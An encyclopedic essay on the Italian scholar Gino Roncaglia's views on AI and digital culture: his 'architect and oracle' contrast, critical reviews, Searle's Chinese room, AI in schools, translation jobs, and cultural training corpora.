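Casati and Roncaglia disagree less than the titles of their books suggest. Casati's point about attention is strong against phones and tablets, but much weaker against a simple e-reader with its connection switched off, which has no banners or messages. His point about layout applies to all of these devices, and Roncaglia largely concedes it. Roncaglia told ELR that a printed page works like a stable map and helps readers remember where things were, whereas the text of an e-book usually shifts with the size of the type. He would like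 designers to find digital equivalents for the large initials and little pointing hands that guided readers of manuscripts and early printed books.

Research on comprehension gives Casati some support. Meglioli reports that studies have often found "screen inferiority", in which people reading on screens are more confident than people reading on paper but do worse on tests of understanding. He adds that the experiments differ too much in method for firm conclusions. Casati wanted schools to test new teaching methods, digital or not, against control groups, but the published evaluation of The Living Book had none.

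## What has he said in public about artificial intelligence?

Roncaglia had been explaining computers on Italian television for 27 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His early programmes for RAI included *MediaMente*, about the internet and new media. In his January 2025 CV, he describes himself as co-author and scientific adviser of *Intelligenze* ("Intelligences"), a series on the challenges of generative AI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of technology, presents the series.

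During the pandemic he devised and presented three RAI programmes for schools, totalling 85 episodes. *Scuola@Casa* ("School at Home") introduced distance teaching in ten episodes, and its sequel, *Scuola@Casa News*, won a 2020 prize from Moige, an Italian parents' association.

He also uses the systems he talks about. His CV mentions ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as well as a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that he installed locally. DeepSeek had released R1 five days before the date on the CV.

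Outside Italy, he appears regularly at the Premio Möbius in Lugano, a Swiss prize for digital culture whose jury he joined in 2004. He was still a judge in 2024, when the prize's programme, *Le SCELTE dell'intelligenza artificiale (IA)* (2024), listed him on the panel for "mutating publishing". In October 2026 he returned as a guest for three days of talks that, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Trent'anni di Premio Möbius* (2026), dealt with digital sovereignty, algorithms and AI.

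### The architect and the oracle

Laterza published his main book on the subject, *L'architetto e l'oracolo* ("The Architect and the Oracle") (Roncaglia, 2023), less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. It continues his argument about fragmentation. Someone or something has to build large and complex works if they are to exist online, and he sees two candidates.

Roncaglia took the names "the Architect" and "the Oracle" from the *Matrix* films, in which both are AI systems. The Architect is an elderly white man in an immaculate office at the top of a skyscraper. The Oracle is a Black woman who receives visitors in her kitchen and works through empathy. Roncaglia uses the Architect to represent knowledge that people plan, classify and control, and the Oracle to represent whatever does not fit their tidy frameworks.

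Encyclopedias are his main example of the architect's work. *Tra semantizzazione del sapere e “fantasia” generativa* (Turbanti 2024), the most detailed review of the book, describes the five stages Roncaglia distinguishes. The first online encyclopedias of the early 1980s contained only text. Multimedia CD-ROMs came next, then Wikipedia, then databases built for the semantic web. In the fifth stage, which may still lie ahead, generative AI would supplement those databases. Roncaglia also points out that Microsoft's Encarta, a cheap CD-ROM launched in 1993, ruined the printed encyclopedia, though Wikipedia is commonly blamed. Wikipedia later ruined Encarta.

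The architect's method takes a lot of work because someone has to enter each fact in a fixed form. Roncaglia writes that information now grows so fast that labelling all of it is almost hopeless.

ChatGPT and similar systems don't need the labels. Their developers first cut an enormous collection of texts into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). During training, the system gives each token a long list of numbers reflecting the contexts in which it occurs. The transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, then weighs each token in a passage against the others. The system uses the tokens so far to calculate which ones are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process.

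If a reader asks where Dante was born, a semantic-web program looks up the stored statement and returns Florence. A language model produces "Florence" because that is a very probable continuation, given the sentences about Dante in its training data. If the question is about an obscure poet, the database may return nothing, while the model may name a plausible town where the poet never lived. Such errors, known as hallucinations, are one reason Roncaglia calls language models "probabilistic oracles".

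He rejects the better-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021. He argues, among other things, that a model can't simply be copying because its tokens are so small. This argument is weak, since medieval copyists also worked letter by letter, and language models can reproduce some of their training texts word for word. Besides, Bender's main complaint was that the models have no access to meaning. Roncaglia has a better answer to that, which also bears on whether machines can be intelligent.

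### Where does Wikipedia belong?

Most reviewers liked the two figures but doubted that they are opposites. Vivarelli (2024), in the library science article *L'architetto e l'oracolo*, calls the opposition only apparent. Capaccioni (2025), in *Gino Roncaglia, L'architetto e l'oracolo*, thinks the two models could inform each other. Roncaglia would probably not object, since he ends the book hoping they will work together.

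Colasanti (2024), in a friendly review in *Il sapere digitale*, raises a more serious difficulty. The book places Wikipedia among the architect's encyclopedias, but careful planning explains only part of its success. Countless people, many without special authority, revise one another's work, and the better versions tend to survive. Colasanti compares this to natural selection, which produces complex animals without a designer. The human mind is also a problem for the contrast. People may not always consciously arrange their words as an architect would, and some of their speech may come from statistical mechanisms like those of the machines.

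In an exchange printed with Vivarelli's review, Roncaglia concedes part of this. He says that the two figures are only a metaphor and that generative AI is not entirely oracular. Researchers know a lot about its mechanisms, and the quality of its answers depends on things they can specify, such as the training texts and the wording of the question. He therefore prefers to call it a grey box rather than a black one. But he maintains that organising knowledge systematically and predicting text from probabilities are still different paradigms.

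That reply makes the oracle less mysterious but leaves Wikipedia's place unclear. A better defence would drop the idea of planning. An editor who finds a mistake about Dante on Wikipedia can see who wrote the sentence, ask for a source and correct it. A language model contains no such sentence to correct, because the information is spread over a vast quantity of numbers. If the contrast is drawn this way, Wikipedia belongs on the architect's side, even though its pages came about chaotically.

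This also explains why Roncaglia puts so much hope in *retrieval-augmented generation*. A program first searches a chosen collection for passages relevant to a question, then a language model uses them to write a fluent answer with references. His favourite example is a system at the European Parliament's archives that answers questions about more than 100,000 documents. The model can still misread a passage, but readers can check the answer against the documents it cites.

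Archives are a good example for him because he used to work in one. In the book, the architect wants an archive arranged to reflect the institution that produced it. The oracle treats the same papers as material to absorb and reuse, and leaves the architect to preserve and describe them. According to Premio Möbius' *Estati e inverni dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), he told an audience in Lugano that AI needs professionals who supply it with precise information.

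Some readers told him that generative AI was a bluff, a fashion that companies were exaggerating for commercial reasons. Roncaglia said in the exchange with Vivarelli that they were deeply mistaken. He thought speculative bubbles might burst, but pointed out that the dot-com crash of 2000 came while the internet was expanding fastest. The finances of AI companies are therefore a poor guide to the value of the research.

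### The architect at school

Schools are highly architectural, with their year groups, subjects, textbooks and curricula. In the interview *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, Roncaglia says that this has made them good at passing on settled knowledge but much worse at dealing with new fields such as AI, which changes before a ministry has decided where it belongs in the curriculum.

He nevertheless insists that "the oracle must not destroy the architect". He welcomes lessons that AI tailors to each pupil but fears they could isolate learners, so he wants schools to keep common objectives and comparable results. He thinks a good mentor, human or artificial, can't replace that structure.

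Exams are a more immediate problem. AI writes competent essays, so a school that relies only on written work no longer knows what it is measuring. Roncaglia wants schools to stop relying exclusively on written tests, but not to give up assessment, which also shows pupils whether they are making progress. He also wants schools to teach pupils to work with AI instead of treating it only as a way to cheat. He does not describe the new tests. Oral exams are an obvious candidate, but they take teachers much longer than marking essays.

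### Intelligence by degrees

*Filosofia dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence"; Roncaglia, 2025) introduces general readers to the history of AI and the philosophical questions it raises. Roncaglia has since explained his own position in interviews.

Like the British mathematician Alan Turing, Roncaglia avoids the question of what intelligence ultimately is. He thinks it is more useful to look at the situations in which people ascribe it. Humans show intelligence through their ability to carry out a range of practical and cognitive tasks efficiently and without help. He thinks people should apply the same test to machines, and that some AI systems are intelligent by that test.

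Roncaglia says the question of whether AI is intelligent need not have a yes or no answer. Animals have various kinds of intelligence, and the botanist Stefano Mancuso even attributes it to plants, which Roncaglia admits may seem a stretch. In humans, intelligence comes with awareness, self-awareness and intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be *about* something, but a machine might have one of these without the others. He warns against treating AI systems as if they were people, and equally against denying them any intelligence because they are not people.

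One consequence is that a chess program has a little intelligence of a narrow kind. Critics may find this absurd. Roncaglia can reply that the program has only a low degree of intelligence, but he would then need to give them some way to tell how low it is.

Many of these critics regard "artificial intelligence" as a contradiction in terms, because they think intelligence requires human understanding and the experience of living in a body. The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, whom Turbanti cites, calls "intelligence" here a *catachresis*, a word stretched beyond its proper meaning, like the "leg" of a table. Roncaglia disagrees, but it isn't obvious how either side could convince the other, since they could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

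The American philosopher John Searle (1980) made a more precise objection in *Menti, cervelli e programmi* ("Minds, Brains and Programs"), arguing that running a program can never be enough to produce intentionality. In his famous example, a person who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding the questions or the answers. According to Searle, a computer likewise has syntax, the rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, or grasp of what they mean.

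Searle allowed that a machine without a human body could have intentionality if it had causal powers equal to those of the brain, but he argued that it could not get them just by running the right program.

Roncaglia and Searle partly agree. In the 2023 book, Roncaglia says that systems like ChatGPT don't understand a text as a human does, and that they lack consciousness and intentionality. Searle accepted that computers can simulate intelligent behaviour. In his article *La mente è un programma*, he describes the view he was attacking, that a program that passed Turing's test would literally be a mind in the same sense as a human mind. Roncaglia says only that such a program would be intelligent to some degree, so part of the dispute is about how to use the word "intelligent".

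They disagree mainly about meaning. Roncaglia rejects the claim that language models have only syntax and statistics. The models work with numbers, but these numbers contain a great deal of information "that we would consider semantic". For example, a model's numbers for "doctor" will resemble those for "nurse" more than those for "gravel". Unlike Leibniz's characteristic numbers, which a philosopher had to assign, these come from training. Vivarelli compares this to the later Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. If Wittgenstein is right, a model that uses words well has at least some of their meaning.

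Searle could reply that the person in the room might be given all these numbers too, and would still know no Chinese. Better performance can't settle the matter, because Searle's example already assumes perfect answers. Roncaglia also writes cautiously of information that *we* would consider semantic, which leaves open that it has meaning only for us.

Searle's argument may be losing some influence. In a review covering a collection of his essays, the Catholic daily Avvenire (2025) reported that experts now find the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's detailed reservations about AI more persuasive. This is one newspaper's impression, and it doesn't show where Searle's argument goes wrong.

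Roncaglia thinks such disputes make philosophy necessary, and not only because AI raises ethical problems. In *L'AI tra tecnologia e filosofia*, an October 2026 interview in Corriere del Ticino, he says that engineers know how to build these systems and understand their low-level mechanisms, but the gap between those mechanisms and what the systems do has become so wide that their behaviour needs interpretation. An engineer can check every multiplication in a model as it summarises a novel and still not know whether to say it has understood the plot. The engineer would first have to decide what "understand" means, which Roncaglia regards as a philosophical problem.

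This is convincing for the word "understand", but it doesn't follow that philosophers can close the whole gap. We need experiments to find out why a model gets one sum right and another wrong. Roncaglia does leave room for other disciplines and mentions the comparison with neuroscience.

In the interview, he draws his own comparison between language models and children learning to speak. Evolution has prepared the human brain for language, he says, so a child learns it just by being exposed to it. A language model starts from an undifferentiated network, which he thinks probably explains why it needs so many more examples. He concludes that large language models certainly don't work like the human brain. He was less firm in the 2023 book, where he suggested that the mind probably has statistical mechanisms similar to those of generative AI. The two statements are compatible if the similarity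 is limited to part of what the brain does.

### Training data, translators and a month at school

Roncaglia's most practical proposals are in *Ecosistema digitale* ("Digital Ecosystem"), a paper that the Chamber of Deputies, his former employer, received in February 2025. The paper discusses what people who manage Italy's cultural heritage need to know about technology, and much of it applies to everybody else.

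He starts with *AI literacy*, the knowledge a person needs to use AI systems competently and to judge when not to rely on them. One reason it matters is that many people wrongly imagine that a chatbot copies its answers from a kind of database of its training texts. Someone who believes this will probably trust the chatbot too much as a source of facts and miss most of what it can do. He adds that the EU's 2022 framework for digital skills is already out of date on AI.

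His remarks on AI safety are brief. He says people must understand, among other things, ethical and value alignment (whether a system acts on the values it should) and the control of some of these systems. He also mentions the need for suitable regulation. He does not develop these points or propose safety measures in the paper.

Roncaglia says companies can collect training texts and pictures from the web cheaply and indiscriminately, whereas a good collection costs much more and may require agreements with copyright holders. Any prejudices in the collection will influence the system's answers. Italy has an exceptional stock of books, paintings, films and recordings, so he asks whether it should let anyone train AI on them or set conditions. One possibility is a certified "cultural corpus", available only to those who give explicit guarantees about its use. He leaves open who would supervise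 it, and says the EU's 2024 AI Act offers at most a few hints.

Roncaglia is more pessimistic about jobs in the paper. Translators and graphic designers were already suffering from competition with AI, and he notes that they understandably stress how much better human work still is. He thinks this lead is shrinking fast, and would be "not at all surprised" if AI soon matched the quality of their work and sometimes surpassed it. According to Capaccioni, he had already written in the 2023 book that machine translation was approaching the level of a good human translator for non-fiction and some simpler literature.

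The forecast is hard to check because he gives no date and no measure of quality. In *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, he says he found the Italian parliament's live translated subtitles perfectly effective and now often reads Chinese and Russian material in translation. This is evidence that AI translation is useful, but he doesn't compare it with a professional's work on the same text. The interview also appeared on the website of a translation company, which has an interest in favorable accounts of the technology.

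The same change could greatly benefit readers. A museum could offer its descriptions in dozens of languages. A blind child and an adult who lost their sight late in life now often get the same description, and the museum could write a different one for each. AI could also describe and label items in the huge collections that archivists have never had time to catalogue, which would give the architect some of the help he needs.

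Roncaglia suggests that adults return to school for a day a week or a month a year, voluntarily but with incentives. People who are now fifty, many of them in responsible jobs, left school before anyone had mapped the human genome or found planets around other stars, and their history lessons often stopped at the Second World War. They have had even less chance to learn about AI.

He thinks two trends could make this possible. Italy expects to have almost 1.5 million fewer people of school age within ten years, which would free some teachers and classrooms. AI may also reduce the amount of work, which would give people time to study if employers shortened everyone's hours instead of dismissing staff. However, the government was planning for about 60,000 fewer school staff over the decade, and an employer who can save money by cutting jobs has little reason to shorten the working week. Roncaglia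 does not estimate the cost, and acknowledges that the idea needs far more study than he could give it in the paper.
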